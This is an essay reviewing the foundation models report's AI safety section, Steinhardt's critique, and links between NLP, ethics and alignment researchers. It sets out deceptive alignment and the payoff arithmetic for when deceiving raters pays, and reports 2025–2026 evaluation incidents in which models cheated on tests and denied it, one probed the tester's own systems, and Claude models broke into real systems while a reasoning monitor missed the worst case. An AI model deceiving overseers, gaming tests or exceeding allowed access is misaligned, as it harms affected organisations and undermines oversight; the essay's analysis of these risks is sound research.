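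The section also suggested that language models could help people check what an agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions) is trying to do. Developers might train the agent to describe in words the task it "believes" it is performing, though they would first have to make such descriptions reliable. The four also expected that future models might learn deception and strategic planning if developers trained many of them together in a simulated world, and that people would struggle to judge work beyond their own expertise, such as new chemical reactions.

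### Why nobody can list a model's abilities

For the near term, the four authors wanted researchers to find out what existing models could do and forecast what later ones would do. They gave three reasons why this is difficult. People can apply a general model in countless ways, so any list of current and planned uses will be incomplete. Abilities also change unexpectedly as models grow. GPT-2, for example, had shown only the barest signs of the ability to be prompted that made GPT-3 so useful. Even for one model and one task, the result depends on the prompt. GPT-3 was much better at addition when users put commas in the numbers.

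Together, these points make it much easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't. One dangerous result is enough to show that the model can produce it, but testers can't try every prompt, so even after a thousand failures they may have missed one that works.

### Two routes to catastrophe

The section describes two ways in which advanced foundation models might contribute to a catastrophe. In the first, a model encounters an unfamiliar situation and fails in several important systems at once. Any AI system can fail in an unfamiliar situation, but one foundation model may be running in weapons, power grids and much of the economy, as well as in the backups meant to catch its mistakes.

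Suppose a power station has a control system and two backups, and each mishandles one emergency in 100. If all three rely on the same model and mishandle the same emergencies, the backups add no protection, although testing each one alone would still show one failure in 100. The later studies of shared failures dealt with areas such as speech recognition and hiring, where people have time to notice failures and recover.

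The second route is the pursuit of a bad goal on a large scale. Some social media recommendation systems maximize clicks or viewing time, which are easy to measure, at the expense of users' well-being. A future government or company might use foundation models to maximize GDP or profit in the same way. Each of these goals involves many smaller problems, from pricing to logistics, and one adaptable model could work on all of them. The section warned that this might cause unintended environmental or geopolitical harm. The social media comparison shows that a simple measure can mislead an institution, but it gives little idea of how much a foundation model would add to the danger.

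The four did not estimate how likely either route was. They called for better forecasts of abilities and risks, new alignment methods, and coordination among governments, laboratories and businesses. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he suspected the section would contain little that was new to his readers. This was probably true of its discussion of reward hacking and corrigibility, but the idea that homogenization could disable several safeguards at once was more distinctive.

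### Steinhardt's objection

Steinhardt liked the report and thought emergence and homogenization were the two most important themes in the subject. His main criticism was that Bommasani and colleagues "did not carry them to their logical conclusions."

He used "emergence" to mean a qualitative change that results from varying a quantity, and he expected such changes to create new risks, some of them suddenly. For example, a model might become able to hack computers before anyone had time to prepare. He also worried about deception, because developers were starting to train models on human ratings, which can reward work that only looks good. He predicted that deception would become more rewarding and more feasible as models improved.

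He argued that homogenization would slow people's reaction because everyone was building on the same huge collections of text and images, which are hard to change. Developers had not even fixed known problems such as harmful stereotypes. He estimated that a new ability took between six months and five years to become widespread after its first signs, while institutions often took years or decades to respond to a technology. Governments had needed more than a year to respond fully to the coronavirus pandemic. He wanted researchers to start thinking a decade ahead.

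The criticism is slightly unfair to the safety section, at least in its 2022 revision, which mentions deception several times and treats correlated failure as a consequence of homogenization. But the section suggests that models would learn deception from human data or from competing with one another. Steinhardt identified a more immediate cause in a method that soon became standard for chatbots.

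Bommasani and Liang thanked him for his commentary that month but did not answer the argument. Their summary of the center's concerns covers inequity, misuse, the environment, law, ethics and economics, but not alignment. It also omits robustness, so they may not have left out alignment deliberately.

### Thought experiments

In January 2022 Steinhardt developed the argument in a series of blog posts. The introduction, *More is different for AI*, contrasts two ways of thinking about risk, which he calls Engineering and Philosophy. In the Engineering approach, researchers start from faults in existing systems and ask which are likely to get worse. In the Philosophy approach, they reason about very advanced systems, often with thought experiments that sound like science fiction. Steinhardt leaned toward Engineering but thought emergence undermined it, because forecasters who only extend current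 trends will miss any new kinds of behavior that appear.

He instead proposed combining several reference points, or "anchors". In *Anchor weights for ML* he gave current AI systems a weight of 4, complex systems such as economies and ecosystems 3, thought experiments 2, and human beings only 0.3. Thought experiments made up a little under a fifth of the total.

In one of his thought experiments, Steinhardt imagined an agent that runs for so long that it learns mostly from what it reads and does along the way rather than from training. He suggested that its behavior might then depend less on what its trainers had rewarded and more on whatever drives it happened to have. The change could also be sudden, because learning from context is much faster than training.

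Jacob Steinhardt's *ML systems will have weird failure modes* describes a thought experiment about a model in training that can plan perfectly and has a different goal from the one its trainers reward. If the model pursues its own goal during training, training will change it. It does better to behave as its trainers want until training ends, then pursue its own goal once people are using it. Alignment researchers call this deceptive alignment.

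Whether waiting pays depends on how much the model values the future. Suppose that training lasts 100 rounds and use lasts another 10,000. Acting on its own goal is worth 1 to the model in each round, and pleasing its trainers is worth nothing. A gain t rounds away counts for γᵗ as much as a gain now. If γ is 0.999, the value of waiting is

0.999¹⁰⁰ + 0.999¹⁰¹ + 0.999¹⁰² + … ≈ 905

A model that acts on its own goal from the start gets at most about 95 before training has finished changing it. If γ is 0.9, however, waiting is worth less than 0.001 and acting at once is worth at least 1, so only a farsighted model has a reason to deceive.

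Steinhardt at first found this story "pretty crazy and implausible", and he still had doubts after thinking it over. He reasoned that a model that really shares its trainers' goal does just as well in training, so training alone doesn't favor a deceptive one. He also thought that a model would probably learn what its trainers want before it could make long-term plans, that most agents, including people, do not maximize any fixed reward, and that detailed stories about the future are almost always wrong. Others were even more skeptical. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, gave deceptive alignment a less than 1% chance of emerging by default in AI powerful enough to transform society.

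Steinhardt expected something roughly like the story, though different in many details, and thought that models might have "drives" comparable to human curiosity or hunger for approval. He compared the situation to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi built in Chicago from layers of uranium. A pile of 56 layers would do nothing, but a pile of 57, left alone, would kill everyone nearby within two hours. Fermi knew from theory and constant measurement where the threshold was, and he had cadmium rods to slow the reaction. AI researchers had no comparable theory or instrument. Forecasts of abilities have improved since then, but mostly for tasks such as school mathematics.

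### When deception pays

In his 2023 post, Steinhardt dropped the assumption that a model has a secret goal. He defined deception as misleading a supervisor instead of doing the task because misleading them earns an equal or better reward. By this definition, a chatbot can be deceptive without intending anything. For example, ChatGPT often claimed not to know things that it did know, possibly because people rated cautious answers above wrong ones.

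The post also explains why serious deception might appear quickly. Suppose people rate answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer that nobody catches gets 6.5, and one that somebody catches gets 1. If p is the chance of getting away with it, deception earns more on average when

6.5p + 1 × (1 − p) > 6

which means that p must be above about 91%. Training would discourage a model that could fool people 90% of the time from trying, and encourage one that could do so 92% of the time. Real cases vary in difficulty, so the change would be less abrupt than this, but a model might still show little deception until it was good at it. Steinhardt thought it more likely than not that deception and long-term planning would both lead to reward hacking in future models.

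### Tests and incidents in 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2025 the evidence was still fairly reassuring. The UK government's AI Security Institute had by then tested more than 30 leading systems, and it summarized its findings in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to a law firm's summary, CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), models could deliberately perform badly when told to, but there was no evidence yet that they tried this spontaneously.

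Google DeepMind had meanwhile tried to show that its models *couldn't* deceive their overseers in a sustained way. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests whether a model can work out its own circumstances and get around oversight. The reasoning is that a model that fails these tests very likely could not carry out a hidden plan. The Gemini models of the time failed them. This is useful evidence, but the safety section's point about prompts applies to it, and it becomes outdated as models improve.

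The results in 2026 were worse. Constantin's (2026) *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported that all five leading models tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. AISI counted cheating with an automated monitor that may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher. In one test that was impossible to solve because of a mistake, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, but it did no damage. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described unauthorized online actions by both companies' agents during a British evaluation.

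These findings support Steinhardt's forecast of reward hacking, and the models' later denials look much like the deception he described. The findings don't show why the models denied it. Training may have rewarded them for hiding their shortcuts, or they may have learned from human writing that people who cheat usually deny it. The second possibility would fit the safety section's explanation better.

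The most thoroughly studied cases are four incidents that Anthropic examined in September 2026. Its Claude models were doing security exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and they broke into real organizations' systems. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

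Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated. To test how much this belief mattered, Anthropic's researchers reran the model from various points in the record with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

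This falls some way short of deceptive alignment. The researchers found no goal beyond the exercise and no attempt to hide anything or evade oversight, so there was no sign of the resistance to correction that worries corrigibility researchers. However, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, which is some evidence to the contrary.

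The thought experiment about long-running agents holds up fairly well. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognize a real system. The model's conviction seems to have depended on the context that had built up during the run.

The incidents are also relevant to the risk that safeguards fail together. Anthropic tested several automated monitors on the records, and most would have caught or blocked the worst case. One kind, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, missed it because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as unreal. Anthropic did not trace this to a flaw shared by the model and the monitor. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one leading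 model to monitor another as typical, so a weakness common to both could be harmful.

Steinhardt's claim about slow institutions has mixed support. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, five years after GPT-3. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company did not find it until August, though it then responded fairly quickly. In a simulated version of the worst case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Homogenization may have helped, since everyone who switches to a better model gets the improvement. The delays came more from slow lawmaking and the difficulty of searching hundreds of millions of records than from everyone using the same models.

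### What neither text foresaw

A deceptively aligned model would behave well during testing and badly in real use. Anthropic's models did almost the reverse, behaving badly in what they described as a test and causing real harm because the test was not sealed off. Neither the safety section nor Steinhardt's posts discussed the possibility that safety testing itself might be dangerous.

The safety section expressed the hope that agents would explain in words what they believed they were doing, and by 2026 they did so routinely. It warned that the explanations might be unreliable, but not that a model might talk itself into a convenient belief and persuade its overseers of it. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave the company's first account of the incidents, treating them as closer to operational failures. In September,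 the company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

Emergent misalignment was another surprise. The section gave bad examples in the data or a badly chosen goal as the likely sources of bad behavior, and Steinhardt expected it to come from greater ability. Neither text suggested that training on insecure code could make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

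## How close were academic researchers on these models to the alignment community?

Academic researchers and the alignment community had little contact in 2021. Two months after the Stanford report, Bowman (2021) observed in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers on long-term AI risk were turning to language models but had "little interaction" with NLP, the field that had studied such models for years. Sam Bowman, an NLP researcher, soon started his own alignment group, and a few others also moved between the two fields. NLP researchers were more open to concerns about alignment than some alignment researchers had expected. AI ethics researchers stayed further away, partly because they disagreed with alignment researchers about politics and about the companies that build the models.

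### People and money

In September 2022 Sam Bowman wrote a guide to the alignment community for newcomers from mainstream AI research. He listed seven organizations at its core, though he warned that the list was subjective. Three were AI companies (DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), and only one, a center at Berkeley, belonged to a university. Members shared some of their work as ordinary papers, but they also relied on the Alignment Forum website, private chat groups, and informal events in Berkeley and Oxford, so an academic who followed AI only through conferences would have missed much of the discussion.

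Jacob Steinhardt, who argued in his reply to the Stanford report that it had not followed its own themes far enough, was one of the 13 people on Bowman's list. He was also a Berkeley professor and had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that this paper defined a technical agenda for the field. The Stanford center made some effort to hear from people like him. Bommasani and Liang thanked seven people for writing extended commentaries on the report, among them Steinhardt, two critics of AI in education and three skeptics of the whole approach. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender declined invitations to the center's workshop, but Margaret Mitchell spoke there.

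Alex Tamkin, who wrote the report's safety section with three others, was also in touch with alignment researchers. He commented on a draft of Bowman's guide, as did Rohin Shah of DeepMind and Jared Kaplan, whom Bowman had listed in the core community.

Bowman had ties to both groups. According to his web page, he earned his doctorate at Stanford in 2016 under Christopher Potts and Christopher Manning, who both later contributed to the foundation models report. In 2022 he started the Alignment Research Group at New York University. His founding statement, on NYU's website, said that NLP research was contributing to technologies much more powerful than the field was used to, with a potentially catastrophic downside that nobody seemed prepared to manage. He encouraged other NLP researchers to take this into account.

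Bowman went on leave the same year, however, and according to his NYU page, he spends most of his time leading a research group at Anthropic. He led the NYU group until 2024 and now works on AI safety at the company. The move was natural for an academic who wanted to study alignment in the largest models, since companies had them. But NYU lost much of the time of one of the few professors who connected the two fields.

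Alignment research had its own funders. Bowman noted in 2021 that Open Philanthropy had given more than $200 million for work on catastrophic risks from AI, and that these risks were a stated motive for much of the research at DeepMind and OpenAI. More ordinary backers funded his own paper on the subject, including Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Apple and the National Science Foundation. None of the Stanford center's disclosed funders was known mainly for supporting alignment. Some of the alignment money was less secure than it looked. Bowman's guide named the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried as a major funder of projects concerned with the long-term future, two months before Bankman-Fried's company collapsed.

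### What NLP researchers believed in 2022

The best evidence of what academics thought comes from a survey that Bowman helped to run. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked NLP researchers in May and June 2022 whether they agreed with about 30 disputed statements, and to guess how many of their colleagues would agree. The lead author, Julian Michael, had earlier written the long rebuttal to Bender and Koller's octopus argument.

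Of the 480 people who finished the survey, 327 had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years. The researchers analyzed only the answers from these 327, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Almost three-quarters worked in universities. Americans were overrepresented, and more than a third of the sample had heard about the survey on Twitter, where arguments about AI were especially heated.

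Of those surveyed, 58% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. AGI usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people can, but the survey left the term undefined because someone would have objected to any definition. Almost as many, 57%, thought that recent large models were significant steps toward AGI. And 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

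The last figure is hard to interpret. Some respondents said that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison and that they would have agreed to a milder statement, so Michael and colleagues thought 36% understated serious concern. But the word "plausible" may have raised the figure. When Bowman presented the results to alignment readers in *Survey of NLP Researchers*, one of them pointed out that the word can mean a 1% chance or merely that something is not impossible. Respondents also had different disasters in mind. Some were thinking of a system that fails in an unfamiliar situation and launches weapons, which does not require an AI with goals of its own.

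The survey also found that women (46%) and people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in NLP (53%) were more likely than the sample as a whole to find such a catastrophe plausible. Michael and colleagues suggested that these groups might be drawing on the harm AI had already done to them. These results complicate the idea that catastrophic risk preoccupies people whom AI does not already harm.

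Respondents judged fairly well how divided their colleagues were about AGI, but they were badly wrong about some other opinions.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Better data and accuracy could in principle solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
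| Ethics can sometimes conflict with scientific progress | 74% | 59% |
| NLP should draw more on fields such as linguistics and the study of how people use computers | 82% | 53% |

NLP researchers thus agreed with "Stochastic Parrots" more than they realized. Most also thought that private firms had too much influence (74%) and that the carbon footprint of large models should be a major concern (60%). But they had more faith in their work than the paper expressed, since 87% expected future NLP research to be good for the world. Among those who did, 32% still thought a catastrophe was plausible.

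The small minority of respondents who trusted in scale have so far been closer to right, although today's models also depend on training methods developed since 2022. Half the respondents expected some important problems to require explicit representations of grammar or word meaning, but the leading models have done remarkably well without them.

Michael and colleagues also looked for opinions that tended to go together. The clearest division was over what language models could do. People who thought the models could understand language were more likely to see progress toward AGI and less likely to complain about the focus on scale. In a second, weaker pattern, people who worried about AGI also tended to worry about carbon emissions and easily misused systems. Evidently, many NLP researchers did not think they had to choose between the concerns of AI ethics and those of alignment. But this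 second pattern explained only 5.5% of the variation in answers, so most people's views did not fall into clear groups.

Alignment researchers had misjudged their colleagues too. One reader of Bowman's post had expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously or consider it potentially catastrophic, and found the results encouraging.

Later surveys asked for probabilities, which are easier to compare. In a 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The respondents were not all NLP researchers, so the difference from 2022 does not show that concern had grown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a newer exercise with more tightly defined terms, in which AI experts, successful forecasters and members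 of the public estimate how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population.

### The case against playing models down

In "The Dangers of Underclaiming," Bowman tried to explain the alignment worry to NLP researchers. From conversations at conferences, he had the impression that most of them either did not know the arguments or saw no connection to language models. He started from the field's familiar distrust of exaggerated claims about its systems, but he thought many researchers now exaggerated the systems' failures, which he called underclaiming.

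One of Bowman's examples involved a 2017 paper by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who later became director of the Stanford center. They showed that a simple automatic change to the passages in a reading test fooled the best systems of the time. The strongest one they studied fell from 81 points out of 100 to 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered test, but an award-winning paper in 2020 still cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analyzed the weaknesses of pretrained models. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and half looked only at BERT.

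If a researcher writes test questions for a model and keeps only those it gets wrong, the model will score zero on the finished test, however good it is. A careful person could also score zero on a test built this way, because people disagree about some answers. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but their scores do not measure ability. Bowman criticized "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" for relying on a related kind of test to argue that language models understand nothing.

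Bowman was more sympathetic to Bender and Koller's argument that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. He accepted it if "meaning" refers to a connection between words and the world outside language. But under that definition, a translation program that built a rich internal model of the world from text alone would still not have learned meaning, so the argument can't be used to predict how well the program will translate. He found several papers that cited the argument as if it showed a practical fault in particular models.

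Bowman thought that underclaiming, or understating what AI systems can do, was bad for work on both current and future risks. Suppose, for example, that a company's resume-screening software saves time and finds good employees. If researchers say the software understands nothing, the company's managers will conclude from their own experience that the researchers are wrong. They may then ignore a warning that the software discriminates against women, even if it is true. Bowman also argued that nobody would prepare for powerful future systems if experts kept saying that existing ones barely worked.

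This is a plausible account of how people lose trust, but Bowman gave no evidence that companies had stopped listening for this reason. A reader of a draft also doubted his explanation of the motive, arguing that researchers in many fields play down existing methods to make their own look better, whether or not there is hype to correct. Bowman agreed that his account had been a little too charitable. If the reader was right, advice about hype will not solve the problem, but Bowman's main practical suggestion would still help. He wanted anyone who reports a failure to say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether someone had designed the test to trick it.

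Bowman's paper was more cautious about alignment itself. It summarized four concerns: that AI could make a few organizations unaccountable, that systems might learn the wrong objectives, that they might seek power as a means to other goals, and that people would find the danger hard to spot. Bowman called none of the arguments conclusive, but he thought NLP researchers had work to do whether or not the concerns were valid. If they were, the field should prioritize interpretability, control and evaluation over making models larger. If not, NLP researchers were well placed to explain why, before the concerns diverted more money or led to unnecessary rules.

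His advice about reporting failures has aged well, given how soon Marcus and Davis's claims about GPT-3's successors went out of date.

### How alignment researchers read the Stanford report

The Alignment Newsletter made the report one of its highlights in the summer of 2021. Rohin Shah, who wrote the summary, found much of the report not very relevant to alignment but was interested in several sections outside the one on AI safety. He noted that the robotics section discussed many of the problems alignment researchers worked on, such as specifying tasks and making systems robust. He liked the theory section's attention to the difference between a model's pretraining data and the data it processes after adaptation. He also recommended the chapters on medicine, law and education to anyone trying to forecast AI's effects over the next five to ten years.

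Shah's reading suggests that the two groups had more technical problems in common than the four pages labeled "AI safety" would indicate.

The alignment community did not always treat academics as considerately in return. In *All of Sam Bowman's Comments + Replies*, Bowman discussed plans to recruit established researchers into alignment and warned that many were put off by "clumsy, arrogant presentations of the basic arguments for concern."

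### Who writes papers with whom?

Roytburg and Miller measured the distance between AI safety and AI ethics by looking at co-authors. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 terms associated with safety and 102 associated with ethics. They then used a language model to remove papers mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers, of which 45% matched only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms and 9% both.

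They next drew a network linking researchers who had written a paper together. They included only the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection, and reported that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. When they shuffled the category labels at random, or rewired the links while keeping each person's number of collaborators the same, they got significantly lower figures. Researchers therefore tended to work with people who shared their concerns.

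The gap between safety and ethics researchers is narrower than the overall figure of 83.1% suggests. Just over half the researchers in the network were "mixed", meaning that their papers matched terms from both lists. Safety specialists had 73.5% of their collaborations with other safety specialists, and ethics specialists had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics specialists. The overall figure is higher than either, so it must depend on how Roytburg and Miller treated the mixed group, which they do not explain.

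They also counted how many pairs of researchers were connected by a chain of at most five collaborations. Of the pairs with one person from each field, 16.9% were connected, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were random. Within ethics, 15.0% of pairs were connected, compared with 23.6% within safety. By this measure, ethics specialists were slightly closer to safety specialists than to one another. This may be because ethics research is more scattered, with fewer large teams.

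Roytburg and Miller also found that the connections between the fields depended on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. That is not much higher than the 52.9% found when the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random, since most research networks have a few very prolific collaborators who connect everyone else.

In this study, "safety" covers more than alignment. The list of terms includes interpretability, resistance to unusual inputs, and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, which many researchers work on without any interest in whether AI might escape human control. The study also leaves out journals, company reports and the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers publish much of their work. It shows a moderate separation between two broad kinds of conference research, but provides little evidence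 of how far the alignment community stood from either.

### Shared work and lasting disagreements

All three groups wanted better tests of AI models. NLP researchers had long built such tests, ethics researchers used them to look for discrimination, and alignment researchers wanted them to detect dangerous abilities. Roytburg and Miller propose combining these aims, for instance in a test that a model passes only if it both treats different groups of people fairly and resists attempts to make it break its rules. A company could then no longer advertise a model as safe after checking only one of the two.

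The groups also shared an interest in understanding how models produce their outputs, though for different purposes. Alignment researchers hope to find a hidden goal by examining a network's internal calculations. An ethics researcher is more likely to ask why a hiring tool rejected someone, and whether that person can understand and challenge the decision. The same technique might help with both, but a diagram of a network's internal parts would not help a rejected applicant much. Both kinds of research require access that companies control, so both groups have reason to support outside audits.

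Academic researchers and the alignment community disagreed more deeply about which harms should come first. Many ethics researchers argue that attention to human extinction takes money and talent away from people whom AI is hurting now. Some engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. In his 2022 guide, Bowman reported a consensus among alignment researchers that the risks could become concrete within about four to 25 years, with more than a 10% chance of a global catastrophe. Whether someone sees the danger as a distraction depends largely on whether they find those estimates credible.

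The argument about timing is somewhat weaker now. AI models broke into real organizations' systems in 2026, so a company losing control of its model is no longer hypothetical. This doesn't settle how to weigh an unlikely disaster that could kill billions of people against discrimination that is already happening.

Alignment researchers disagree about whether to build large models at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, believes that any superintelligence built with current methods would wipe out humanity. Others in the field think that AGI could bring extraordinary prosperity if its developers can align it, and some work for companies trying to build it. Yudkowsky and Bender would both tell a company not to build a much larger model, but Yudkowsky would object that it might become too capable, while Bender doubts that it would ever understand anything.

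The two fields also differed over how to treat those companies. Bowman described AI ethics researchers as openly political, generally on the left, and hostile to big technology firms, while alignment researchers, he said, tended to avoid contentious politics and build coalitions. He thought this followed partly from the problems they worked on. American or European regulation can do a great deal about a biased hiring tool used there, but it can't by itself prevent a global catastrophe if a laboratory elsewhere carries on, and it may slow down the most careful developers. But many alignment researchers also worked for these companies, whereas Google's best-known ethics team had lost both its leaders.

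By 2025 people from all three groups were at least contributing to the same documents. Bommasani, Liang and Julian Michael all contributed to the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Deborah Raji, the auditing specialist who had wanted a more modest name for foundation models, and Stuart Russell, one of the earlier figures in Bowman's guide to alignment, also contributed. The report has a section on bias and discusses the danger of relying on a few models, so Roytburg and Miller are too harsh when they complain that it largely neglects bias and fairness.

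Their complaint fits recent American state laws on frontier models better. California's SB 53, for instance, does not cover unfair hiring. Other laws do, such as New York City's audit requirement. Legislators have thus addressed the concerns of AI ethics, but mostly in separate laws from those on frontier models, much as researchers had written about the two sets of concerns in separate papers.
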